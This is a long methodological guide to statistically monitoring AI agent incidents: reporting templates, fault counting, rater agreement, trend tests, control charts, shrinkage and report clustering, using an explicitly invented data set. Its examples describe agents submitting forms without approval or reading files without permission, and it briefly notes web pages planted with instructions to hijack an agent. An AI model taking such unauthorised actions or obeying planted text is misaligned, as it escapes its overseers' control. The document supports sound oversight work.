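Anyone designing such a record can borrow from existing formats, but most of them serve other purposes. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft template for notifying national authorities. The Commission also has a template for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises what providers of these models have to report.

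| Format | Time | Place | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and colleagues, 29 criteria | Date of first known occurrence; version (both optional) | Country, industry and business function (optional) | Eight broad types plus "other"; highest level of autonomy (optional) |
| European Commission, high-risk systems | Start, end, detection, awareness of the duty to report, submission; software version | Country | Intended purpose of the system |
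| General-purpose models, as act legal summarises the duties | Start and end; model | No separate item, but the chain of events may cover it | Inputs, as part of the root cause analysis |
| Ezell and colleagues, AI agents | Timestamps; exact model and system version; change logs | Tools, what they enable and what access they require | User prompts; unclear or conflicting instructions; limits on time or resources |

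The OECD's seven mandatory criteria cover the title, the description, the system's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. None covers time, place or task, so a valid report could leave out the date. Under the criterion for autonomy, submitters give the highest level the system is capable of, which may be well above the level it had in the run that went wrong. Perset and colleagues expect some organisations to make more of the criteria mandatory, and a developer that wants to compare incidents by time, place and task should do so.

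The Commission's high-risk template records dates the most carefully. But it has no fields for tools, permissions or autonomy, and its prescribed format for the date and time of detection has room only for the date. A date alone is a coarse record for a developer whose agents make nearly 5,000 runs a day.

Both of the Commission's templates are for serious incidents, but reports on general-purpose models can also include minor ones. According to act legal, providers must include any patterns from their monitoring that they can reasonably connect to the serious incident, such as data on near misses. A developer that has kept good records of its minor incidents will have such data to report.

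The classification by Ezell and colleagues comes closest to what a safety team needs. It sorts possible causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as tools and instructions; and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The contextual factors correspond closely to place and task. Cognitive errors are better left to an investigator, because identifying them takes interpretation and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

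Their framework is for finding the causes of an incident, so it doesn't record how many runs passed without one. The other three formats don't either. The closest is the OECD's optional question about how widely a system is deployed, with answers from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment". A developer using any of these formats has to record exposure separately.

### Counting faults and occurrences

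Suppose a wrong setting lets agents submit forms without approval, and they do so in a thousand runs before anyone notices. The developer could count this as one incident or as a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this question among the field's open problems. The EU rules permit a provider to report several similar incidents together, as long as it meets the deadline for the earliest, but this doesn't settle how the developer should count them in its own records.

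The developer should count both distinct faults and occurrences, keeping a list of each. Each occurrence is listed with its run number, date and cell, and a link to the fault that caused it. Two occurrences belong to the same fault if the same behaviour arose under the same conditions and one repair would have prevented both. An agent that presses "submit" five times in a run adds one occurrence, because exposure is also counted in runs.

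The number of occurrences measures how often the system put someone at risk, while the number of faults measures how many separate things need repair. If one broken login page caused 12 of the 18 reports from web research, the developer would have seven faults to repair. Repairing that page would lower the rate from 0.6 per 1,000 runs to 0.2, the same as for coding in the sandbox. Applying the square root rule for judging chance to all 18 reports would also be misleading, because those 12 weren't independent.

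Deciding which incidents share a fault takes care. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar harm. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, but a coarse classification would group them together, and a team might then repair one fault and close both cases. The opposite mistake is to record five faults when a model works around five broken pages, although all five incidents come from the same underlying behavior. Fault numbers should therefore be provisional. An investigator can merge or split faults later without losing information, as long as the list of occurrences is left unchanged.

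If a monitor and a user both report the same run, the developer should count one incident but keep both reports. The overlap between sources will later help the developer estimate how many incidents neither source caught.

### Checking the classifications

The values in some fields depend on who fills them in. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because its founder assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole archive. A developer comparing cells needs classifications to be more consistent than this, whether people or language models make them.

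The usual check is to double-code a sample: two raters classify the same reports without seeing each other's answers. For example, a member of the safety team and a language model might both read the same 50 of the 100 reports and decide whether each incident was a precursor.

| | Model: precursor | Model: not a precursor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: precursor | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Person: not a precursor | 4 | 28 | 32 |
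| Total | 16 | 34 | 50 |

The person and the model agree on 40 of the 50 reports, or 80%. The person labels 36% of the reports "precursor" and the model labels 32%. If their labels were unrelated, both would choose "precursor" for 0.36 × 0.32 = 11.5% of the reports and both would reject it for 0.64 × 0.68 = 43.5%, so they would agree on 55% by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

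kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but these bands are conventions. With 50 reports, the estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.31 to 0.80.

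The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose each rater had found only two precursors, with none in common. They would have agreed on 46 of the 50 reports, or 92%, but kappa would have been −0.04.

The disagreements are more useful than the score because they show which category is weak. The team might find that seven of the ten disagreements concern agents that read files without permission but changed nothing, and that the instructions don't cover reading. It can then add a rule, such as treating such an incident as a precursor if the files contained passwords or personal data. The raters should test the new rule on reports they haven't discussed. If they still often disagree about a category after a revision or two, the team should merge it with another or stop using it to compare cells.

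A high kappa doesn't show that the classifications are correct. Two copies of the same language model may agree because they make the same mistake, so at least one of the raters should be a person. Transcripts can also contain hostile text, such as instructions planted on a web page to hijack an agent, and that text could also mislead a model that later classifies the incident.

Misclassified reports distort rates most in cells with few reports. If a rater wrongly moves two reports from web research to form filling, the rate for form filling rises from 2.5 to 3.5 per 1,000 runs, while the rate for web research falls only from 0.60 to 0.53. Form filling has only five reports, so the developer should have two people read each one.

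## Finding patterns in time

Reliability engineers call equipment that is repaired after a failure, rather than replaced, a repairable system, and they want to know whether its failures are becoming more or less frequent. An AI agent resembles a repairable system because its developer usually responds to an incident by changing a prompt or a permission and then running the agent again. If incidents keep becoming more frequent, either the repairs aren't working or something new has gone wrong, and both are reasons for a review.

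In the invented data set, 37 reports come from coding in internal repositories. Suppose 12 of them involve the same tool, with incidents on days 6, 19, 31, 42, 50, 57, 63, 68, 72, 76, 79 and 82 of the 84-day period. Four fall in the first half and eight in the second. The tool may be getting worse, but chance can also produce an uneven split.

### What chance alone produces

The usual model of incidents with no pattern in time is a Poisson process, in which incidents occur independently and at a constant rate. Twelve incidents in 12 weeks is an average of one a week, and at that rate a Poisson process gives no incidents in about 37% of weeks, one in 37%, two in 18% and three or more in 8%. The developer should therefore expect roughly one week per quarter with three or more incidents, even if nothing about the tool has changed.

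*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, explains that engineers often assume a constant failure rate because most equipment fails at a steady rate for most of its life. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because a developer may replace the model every few months. A constant rate is still a useful baseline, since a developer can measure how far its own reports depart from it.

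### Testing for a trend

The Laplace test compares the average date of the incidents with the middle of the period:

U = (mean event time − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

T is the length of the period and n is the number of incidents. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) explains why this works. If the rate is constant, the incidents fall like points picked at random along the period, so their average time should be close to the midpoint. The second bracket is how far chance typically moves that average.

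For the 12 incidents, the mean is day 53.75 and the midpoint is day 42. Chance typically moves the mean by 84 / √144 = 7 days, so U = 11.75 / 7 = 1.68. A positive value means that incidents are concentrated late in the period. (Some references reverse the sign, including NIST, where a high value indicates improvement.)

A constant rate would give a U of at least 1.68 about 5% of the time. This one-sided probability is right for a team that decided beforehand to look only for worsening. A team that would also have acted on an improvement should double it, to about 9%. A team that tests 20 tools should expect one of them to reach the 5% level by chance, so it shouldn't report the worst-looking tool's result as if that tool were the only one tested.

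The test also misses many real trends when there are few incidents. If a tool's incident rate climbs steadily to three times its starting level, 12 incidents give an average U of only about 1. The developer would need about 70 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

The Laplace test doesn't measure how fast the rate is changing. For that, engineers often fit the power-law model, also called Crow-AMSAA after Larry Crow and the US Army organisation where he helped to develop it in the 1970s. In this model, the expected number of incidents by day t is n × (t/T)^b. The shape, b, is 1 if the rate is constant, above 1 if it is rising and below 1 if it is falling. The standard estimate is

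b = n / (sum of ln(T/t) over all incidents)

For the 12 incidents the sum is 7.56, so b = 12 / 7.56 = 1.59. The estimated rate on the last day is b times the average rate, or about one incident every 4.4 days instead of one every seven. But the 95% confidence interval for b runs from 0.82 to 2.60, which includes b = 1, a constant rate. Minitab's *What is a trend test?* recommends keeping the constant-rate model when a trend test finds too little evidence of a change, because that model is simpler, although the power law may still be right.

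An example from NIST shows the opposite trend. A machine failed ten times in a 1,500-hour test, at hours 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1299 and 1478, so the gaps between failures tended to get longer. The estimated shape is 0.54. The Military Handbook test, which goes with the power-law model, gives about a 1% probability that chance alone would produce this much improvement. The Laplace test gives 9% for the same failures. The tests respond to different kinds of trend, so a team should choose one before it looks at the dates.

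### Repeating the test on exposure

So far we have measured time by the calendar. Lindqvist points out that "time" can be any measure that keeps increasing, such as operating hours, cycles or kilometres. For an AI tool, the natural choice is the number of runs to date.

Suppose daily use of the tool rose steadily from 200 runs to 600. The quarter then had 33,600 runs, only 12,600 of them in the first 42 days. To repeat the Laplace test, the developer replaces each incident's date with the share of all runs completed by then. The incident on day 42 moves from 50% of the way through the period to 37.5%, and the one on day 63 moves from 75% to 66%. The average position falls from 64% to 56%, and U falls to 0.77. A constant rate per run would produce a value at least that high 22% of the time. The power-law shape falls to 1.18.

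The raw rates also show that growth in use explains most of the apparent trend. The tool had four incidents in the first 12,600 runs and eight in the next 21,000, or 0.32 and 0.38 per 1,000 runs.

These invented dates are tidier than real ones, however. The reverse arrangement test, also in NIST, counts the pairs in which a later gap between incidents is longer than an earlier one. Twelve incidents give 66 pairs. About 33 should count if there is no trend, and 16 or fewer is strong evidence of worsening. Only five count when the gaps are measured by date, and 16 when they are measured in runs. Both results are strong evidence because the gaps shrink almost without interruption. If real reports gave such conflicting results, the developer should look at what changed during the quarter before dismissing the trend.

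### Watching week by week

A trend test is applied after a period ends. For a warning during the quarter, a developer can use a control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. The team plots each week's count against a limit that counts rarely exceed by chance, usually the average plus three times its square root. The full data set averages 8.3 reports a week, so the limit is 8.3 + 3 × 2.9 = 17. At a constant rate, a week with 17 or more reports would occur by chance only about once in three and a half years. If use varies, the limit should too. A week with twice as many runs as usual should have about 17 reports, so its limit is 29.

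Control charts detect sudden jumps well but slow drift poorly, because they judge each week separately. A cumulative-sum chart carries small excesses forward, so they add up. Suppose the tool averaged one report every two weeks in earlier quarters, when it had 1,400 runs a week. Each week, the team adds the number of new reports to a running total and subtracts an allowance of 0.75, one and a half times the usual weekly count. The team resets the total to zero if it drops below zero, and investigates if it reaches 3. At the old rate, a false alarm would occur about once every 80 weeks.

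The tool's weekly counts for the quarter are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2. The running total reaches 3 in week 11, which raises an alarm. A control chart with the same baseline would raise an alarm only if a single week had three reports, and no week did. But the alarm in week 11 comes from the growth in the tool's use. If the team increases the allowance in proportion to the number of runs, the total never rises above 0.2.

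### Bursts, and copies that fail together

Sometimes a team is concerned about a burst of incidents within a few days. Suppose six of the 18 web-research reports in a quarter fall within the same seven days. If the team had named that week in advance, the probability of six or more would be under 0.3%. But the team probably noticed the week because it was bad, and a quarter contains many seven-day stretches. The scan statistic allows for this by giving the probability that at least one window of that length contains six or more reports. Here it is about 12%, so the burst isn't remarkable. Seven reports in seven days would be, at about 2%. The team has to fix the length of the window beforehand, because trying every length makes it easier to find a burst by chance.

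Bursts also matter because copies of one model can fail together, as in the earlier example of the broken login page. Such incidents don't fit a Poisson process, which requires events to be independent.

The variance-to-mean ratio of the weekly counts is a simple check of whether reports follow a Poisson process, for which the ratio is close to 1. Suppose the 40 reports from the offline sandbox are spread over the 12 weeks as 2, 5, 1, 3, 0, 4, 2, 13, 1, 4, 3 and 2. The mean is 3.3 and the variance is 11.3, so the ratio is 3.4. A Poisson process would give a ratio above 1.8 only 5% of the time. When judging whether a pattern is due to chance, these 40 reports count as about 12 independent ones (40 / 3.4).

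Most of the excess comes from the week with 13 reports. If one fault caused 11 of them, that week had only three distinct faults, which is ordinary. The developer should review why so many copies failed at once, but shouldn't conclude that the sandbox has become more dangerous in general. A steady rise in use can also raise the ratio, so the team should correct for exposure first.

Incidents that arrive in groups can also cause false positives in the trend tests. Lindqvist cites simulations in which the Laplace test was seriously misleading for failures that didn't follow a Poisson process, since a few very long gaps can look like a trend. One remedy, the Lewis-Robinson test, divides U by the ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their mean. If the gaps were twice as uneven as in a Poisson process, a U of 1.68 would shrink to 0.84.

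The same model can also fail at many companies at once. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. They worry that insurers could face claims from many customers for one defect. (Trout works for an AI underwriting company.) A deployer may also miss a shared defect, because it might see two odd reports on the same day and be unable to tell that a hundred other companies saw the same thing.

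### Which method to use

The numbers below are rules of thumb.

| Question | Method | Incidents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rate drift over a finished period? | Laplace test | About 10 to use it at all; about 70 to reliably detect a threefold rise |
| How fast is the rate changing? | Power-law model | About 50 to estimate the shape to within 30% |
| Was this week unusual? | Control chart | About five expected per week, and some 20 earlier weeks as a baseline |
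| Is the rate creeping up now? | Cumulative-sum chart | One every week or two, if the normal rate is known |
| Was there a burst? | Scan statistic | Five can be enough if four fall in one week of a quarter |
| Are incidents arriving in groups? | Variance-to-mean ratio | Two or more per week on average, for at least 10 weeks |

With fewer than about five incidents, it's better to read the transcripts than to test the dates.

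### How false trends arise

Late reports make recent weeks look safer than they were. Suppose ten incidents occur every week. Staff record four of them in the same week, three a week later, two after two weeks and one after three. At the end of week 12, the records contain ten incidents for each week up to week 9, then nine for week 10, seven for week 11 and four for week 12. The rate seems to have fallen by 60% when it hasn't changed. A developer that knows its usual delays can divide each recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived by then. For week 12, that gives 4 / 0.4 = 10. It can also leave out the latest weeks.

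Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news articles about an incident may appear months or even years later. Their software for searching incident databases therefore ignores the most recent three months. The OECD's monitor groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of an old incident can enter the database as a new one.

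A new monitor can make reported incidents rise even when the incident rate hasn't changed. If one began scanning the tool's runs on day 43 and doubled the share of incidents that reached the records, a constant incident rate would give about four reports before that day and eight after it. The test on exposure can't detect this, because the number of runs is correct and only the chance that an incident gets reported has changed. The developer can repeat the test using only sources that operated throughout the quarter. If it still has the old transcripts, it can also run the new monitor on them.

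A model release can change the incident rate overnight, and it often attracts more users at the same time. The power-law model assumes smooth change, so it would spread a sudden jump over several weeks. It's better to compare incidents per run before and after the release, and to look for trends only within one version. If people used the new version for harder tasks, the before-and-after comparison also needs a breakdown by task.

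Publicity can raise the number of reports without any new incidents, because people start reporting things they would previously have ignored. It can also distort estimates of how much harm an incident did. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries about general patterns: an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms.

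A company's policies can do the same. Trout and colleagues used OpenAI's content moderation figures as one measure of incidents, but they had to exclude a bulk removal of shared links in 2024. OpenAI removed the links after dropping a feature, and these removals would have made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year.

### When nobody knows the exposure

The developer in the example can correct for how much its system is used because it has logs of every run, but people who rely on public reports usually can't. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of harms can't be interpreted without the number of opportunities for harm. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or twice as many systems may be in use.

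He considers autonomous vehicles the exception, because regulators can compare crashes with miles driven. In hiring, nearly all large US employers use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many decisions AI influences. In healthcare, he describes three possible denominators, each of which gives a different rate for the same harms: every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and every patient visit in which AI is active.

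The choice of denominator can create a trend. If an agent's runs become twice as long, incidents per run can double while incidents per step stay the same. Santoro is right that a count alone isn't enough to distinguish between his explanations, but dividing by a denominator doesn't correct for changes in reporting.

Trout and colleagues tried to estimate a trend from public data. They combined several measures of incidents, including lawsuits and banned accounts, and several measures of use, including active users and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%. It fell most, by over 90%, when they compared public incidents with business spending on models. But when they compared OpenAI's moderation actions with the messages its users sent, the ratio fell by only 12.5% in the one year with data. They call their overall finding directional because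 it rests on three annual data points and mixes measures with different biases. Even the direction is weak evidence about agents, because most of the measures of use concern consumers.

### A framework that allows no verdict

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more cautious procedure for comparing two periods. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately, preferably by direct measurement, otherwise from partial sources or expert judgement. If the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Otherwise, the analyst assigns one of four labels based on the two trends.

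| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish both directions, the verdict is "unclassifiable". The software draws thousands of possible values for harm and exposure from the analyst's stated uncertainty and reports how much weight each label gets.

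Reported crashes of autonomous vehicles in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million miles to 187 million, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

The chatbot case is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations in which users sought support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts rose from 4 million to 12 million, and harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million. These estimates gave "mitigating" 59% of the weight and "unclassifiable" 32%. But they calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the total by an assumed share of bad responses, which they took from OpenAI's figures for its own models and applied to every provider. The fall in harm per conversation therefore depends entirely on whether OpenAI's improvement also happened at other providers.

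They gave no verdict on AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, where any label would have been a guess. In one set of industry records, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole sector rose by 40%. No source counted failed attacks.

The framework has an advantage when reports are incomplete, because the share of incidents that goes unreported cancels out of the comparison if it is the same in both periods. It doesn't cancel if a new monitor or a news story changes that share between the periods. The framework compares only totals, so it can't detect a spike that begins and ends within one period.

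The simple grid classifies the tool in internal repositories as "escalating", because incidents per 1,000 runs rose from 0.32 to 0.38 while use grew. But those rates come from counts of four and eight, which chance alone could plausibly make wrong by factors of 2.7 and 2 respectively. With those uncertainties included, "unclassifiable" gets about 77% of the weight and "escalating" 15%. These dates give the developer no good reason to move the tool up its review list, though the incidents themselves might still justify a review if several are precursors.

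## Finding patterns by place and task

One kind of work can go wrong far more often than the rest even when the overall incident rate stays flat. To find it, the developer compares the number of reports in each cell with the number expected if every cell had the same rate. The invented data set has 100 reports in 400,000 runs, or 0.25 per 1,000. At that rate, 200,000 runs in the offline sandbox would produce 50 reports, and 2,000 runs of form filling would produce half a report.

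| Cell | Reports | Runs | Expected reports | Ratio | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in an offline sandbox | 40 | 200,000 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Coding in internal repositories | 37 | 168,000 | 42 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Research on the live web | 18 | 30,000 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.0008 |
| Form filling on the live web | 5 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.0002 |

The sandbox has the most reports but the lowest rate, and the reverse is true of form filling. If form filling had an ordinary rate, five or more reports would occur in only about 2 of every 10,000 quarters. Five reports are therefore enough to rule out an ordinary rate, but too few to show how high the rate is.

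The probabilities assume that incidents are independent. If one broken login page caused 12 of the 18 web-research reports, as in the earlier example, the probability of 0.0008 is much too low. The developer should also check whether the five form-filling reports come from a single fault. The ratios compare numbers of reports rather than incidents, so a cell that a monitor watches closely will look worse than it is.

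### Pareto charts

Quality engineers often display counts in a Pareto chart, which has bars in descending order and a line showing their cumulative share. Joseph Juran popularised the idea in quality control and named it after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The chart helps a team find the few causes of most of its problems.

In a Pareto chart of the four cells, the sandbox comes first, and the cumulative share of reports rises from 40% to 77%, 95% and 100%. Form filling comes last, so a team that worked from left to right would reach it only after reviewing the other three. The chart is more useful when each bar represents a fault instead of a cell. If the login page caused 12 reports and one sandbox fault caused 11, fixing both would eliminate almost a quarter of the reports.

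The bars can also show the excess, which is reports minus expected reports. Web research has the largest excess at 10.5, followed by form filling at 4.5, and both coding cells are below zero. The excess estimates how many reports a quarter the developer would avoid by bringing a cell down to the average. The ratio shows how risky a single run is compared with the average. The ratio is more useful to a team that expects form filling to grow, because the excess will grow with the number of runs.

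### Why small cells mislead

A cell with 2,000 runs a quarter can't have an average ratio in any one quarter, even if its true rate is average. It will have no reports in 61% of quarters, for a ratio of 0; one report in 30%, for a ratio of 2; and two or more in the remaining 9%, for a ratio of at least 4. If a developer has many small cells, some will rank at the top and others at the bottom, mostly by chance.

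Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling each ratio towards the average, and it pulls small cells the most. The developer first chooses a prior, which is a distribution describing how much it expects cells to differ before it looks at their reports. The usual choice for ratios of counts is a gamma distribution with a mean of 1. Its shape, s, controls the spread. The estimate is then

shrunken ratio = (reports + s) / (expected reports + s)

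Using a shape of 2 means assuming that about 95% of cells have true ratios between 0.12 and 2.8. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary reports to each cell, along with enough imaginary runs to expect two reports. For form filling, the ratio falls from 10 to (5 + 2) / (0.5 + 2) = 2.8. For web research, it falls only from 2.4 to 2.1, because that cell has more data.

| Cell | Raw ratio | Shape 0.5 | Shape 2 | Shape 10 |
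|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox coding | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Internal coding | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Web research | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Form filling | 10 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The choice of prior can change the ranking. Form filling ranks first if the prior's shape is below 4.75, but web research overtakes it above that value. Even with a shape of 2, there is only about a 71% chance that form filling has the higher true rate. The developer can estimate the shape from how much cells differed in earlier quarters, but four cells are too few to do this well. The developer should therefore try several shapes and treat two cells as tied if their order changes.

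Insurers use the same method to set prices for groups with little claims history, and they call the weight given to a group's own record its credibility. In the example, this weight is the expected count divided by the expected count plus s, or 20% for form filling and 79% for web research. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies a more elaborate version to 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars over 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. The cities' own records got weights of 12% to 46%, and shrinkage predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately.

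Jang first tried a common default prior that let cities differ more, but its predictions for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude. A tighter prior fixed this, but with so few cities, the narrower range comes largely from the analyst's judgement.

A more basic objection is that shrinkage treats all cells as the same kind. Jang points out that a mile in Phoenix and a mile in Miami differ in pedestrians, junctions and weather, and proposes borrowing more information from similar cities. Jang calculates that the benefit would be detectable only with about 12 cities.

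The same objection applies to form filling, because it needs permission to submit and sandbox coding doesn't. Pulling its rate towards the average of all runs gives 0.7 reports per 1,000, while pulling it towards the live-web average, with the same shape, gives 1.5. The second estimate seems more sensible, since both live-web cells expose the agent to pages the developer doesn't control.

### Searching many cells

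Suppose the developer splits its coding runs into 40 cells by programming language and repository. It flags every cell whose count would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If no cell is unusual, it will still flag two on average and has about an 87% chance of flagging at least one.

The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of cells, which gives 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. This makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real clusters. A team choosing what to review can usually tolerate some false alarms, because each one leads only to an unnecessary review. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that limits the share of false alarms among the flagged cells.

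1. For each cell, calculate the probability of at least that many reports by chance.
2. Sort the probabilities from smallest to largest.
3. Choose what share of the flagged cells may be false alarms, such as 10%.
4. Give each cell a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of cells, times the chosen share. The third of 40 cells gets 3/40 × 10% = 0.0075.
5. Find the last cell in the list whose probability is within its limit. Flag it and every cell ranked before it.

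In this example, seven of the 40 cells have probabilities below 5%.

| Rank | Probability | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (form filling) | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 (web research) | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0210 | 0.0125 | No |
| 6 | 0.0340 | 0.0150 | No |
| 7 | 0.0470 | 0.0175 | No |

The third cell exceeds its own limit, but the procedure flags it because the fourth is within its limit. Dividing the threshold by 40 would have flagged only the first two. The 10% is an average over many uses of the procedure, so all four cells could be real clusters, or two could be false. That average holds only if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

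The procedure can't correct for comparisons that nobody counted. If an analyst notices three reports from a Tuesday afternoon about the same repository and then defines a cell to contain them, the analyst has in effect compared every combination of repository and time. The team should define its cells before it looks at the reports.

Alternatively, the developer can use one quarter to find suspicious cells and the next quarter to test only those. The new data can't have influenced the choice of cells, so the ordinary 5% threshold works for a single cell. But small cells take a long time to confirm. Form filling would need at least three reports in another 2,000 runs to pass. That would happen 88% of the time if its true rate were 10 times the average, but only 17% of the time if it were 2.8 times the average. In the second case, the developer would probably dismiss a real problem.

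The developer could instead stage 20,000 form-filling runs on practice sites and check them the same way it checks real ones. If the true rate is 2.8 times the average, this would raise the chance of confirming it to 89%, provided the agents behave the same way on practice sites as on real ones. For five reports, though, reading the transcripts first is quicker.

### When nobody recorded the runs

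Drug regulators receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. They therefore look for disproportionality, where one side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. A developer that has lost its run logs, or an analyst with only a public database, can use the same method on AI incident reports.

Suppose the analyst divides the 100 reports into unauthorised actions and everything else.

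| | Unauthorised action | Other incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Coding | 11 | 66 | 77 |

Unauthorised actions make up 61% of the live-web reports and 14% of the coding reports. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, which is 4.3. A related measure, the reporting odds ratio, divides the odds instead, giving (14/9) / (11/66) = 9.3. Under a common rule for drugs, which Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, a pattern needs a closer look if there are at least three reports, the proportional reporting ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The live-web reports meet all three conditions.

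Neither measure shows how often unauthorised actions occur. There were 32,000 live-web runs, and unauthorised actions were about 15 times as frequent per run there as in coding. If the same reports had come from 4 million live-web runs, unauthorised actions would be less frequent there than in coding, but the proportional reporting ratio would still be 4.3.

A disproportionality measure can also rise when a setting becomes safer. If the developer repairs most of the other faults on the live web, and reports of them fall from nine to two, the ratio rises from 4.3 to 6.1 although the agents take no more unauthorised actions than before. And if every type of incident is 10 times as common in one setting, each type's share of the reports there will look normal and the measure will miss the problem. So disproportionality can suggest which behaviour to look for in a given setting, but it can't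 identify the most dangerous setting.

### Grouping free-text reports

All these methods compare categories that someone has already defined. A new problem may appear only in the written descriptions. For example, agents may be treating an unanswered request for approval as a yes, and the form may have no field for that. Software can help find groups of reports that describe the same new problem, in four steps.

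1. A language model turns each description into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so each report becomes a point in a space where related reports lie close together.
2. A density-based clustering algorithm looks for crowded regions. The analyst sets how close the points must be and how many make a group. Reports with too few neighbours stay outside every group.
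3. A person reads the reports in each group, gives it a name, and checks the transcripts to see whether the incidents share a cause.
4. The developer works out how many runs could have produced that kind of incident and tests the rate on later data, because it found the group by searching.

K-means, an older and simpler method, puts every report into one of a fixed number of groups, even reports that fit none of them. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman used it in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) to sort 2,380 records of US crashes involving partly or highly automated vehicles into four groups. They replaced categories such as weather with code numbers before measuring how far apart the records were, so rain can count as closer to snow than to clear skies just because of the numbers chosen. They also found that crashes were concentrated between 2 and 7 p.m.,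 but they had no data on miles driven at each hour, so the pattern may only reflect how many people drive home then.

In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to match news reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database. Several reports often describe the same incident, and editors have to link them by hand. The software ranked the database's incidents by their similarity to each report. Russo and colleagues used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and tested the software on 475 reports that it hadn't trained on.

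The best model ranked the correct incident in its top three for 98.2% of the reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search. When given only the reports' titles, it did so for 77.2%. With more training data, accuracy rose overall from 92.1% to 95.3% but dropped to 88.3% in between, although Russo and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

This is strong evidence that embeddings can match accounts of the same event. In one example, both reports describe a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, so they share many unusual details. It's harder to recognise that two different events have the same cause. Two agents could both ignore a missing approval, one while placing an order and the other while editing a patient's file, and the descriptions might have almost no words in common. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing texts may miss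 causes that the reports don't describe. Their test also didn't measure whether the software can tell that a report belongs to no existing incident, which matters most for spotting new problems.

*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a post by three business students on the database's blog, came closer to the four steps. The students embedded the database's news reports, assigned topics with a statistical model, clustered the reports by density and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Reports on self-driving cars formed a clear cluster throughout. Reports on robots were prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then faded, and reports on ChatGPT and other generative AI grew rapidly in 2023.

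Chen and colleagues rightly interpret these as changes in what journalists covered. The archive has nearly five reports per incident on average, so one famous crash can form a cluster by itself, and unreported crashes don't appear at all, however many there were. They also attribute a dip in 2022 to limits in data collection. Nobody has peer-reviewed or replicated their analysis, and it doesn't show that robots became safer after 2018.

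Clustering software can also group reports by the reporter's wording. If a monitor starts every alert with the same two sentences, its reports will look alike even when the incidents differ. If a clerk writes that "an order arrived that nobody placed" and an engineer describes the same fault as a failed permission check, the software may put the two reports in different groups.

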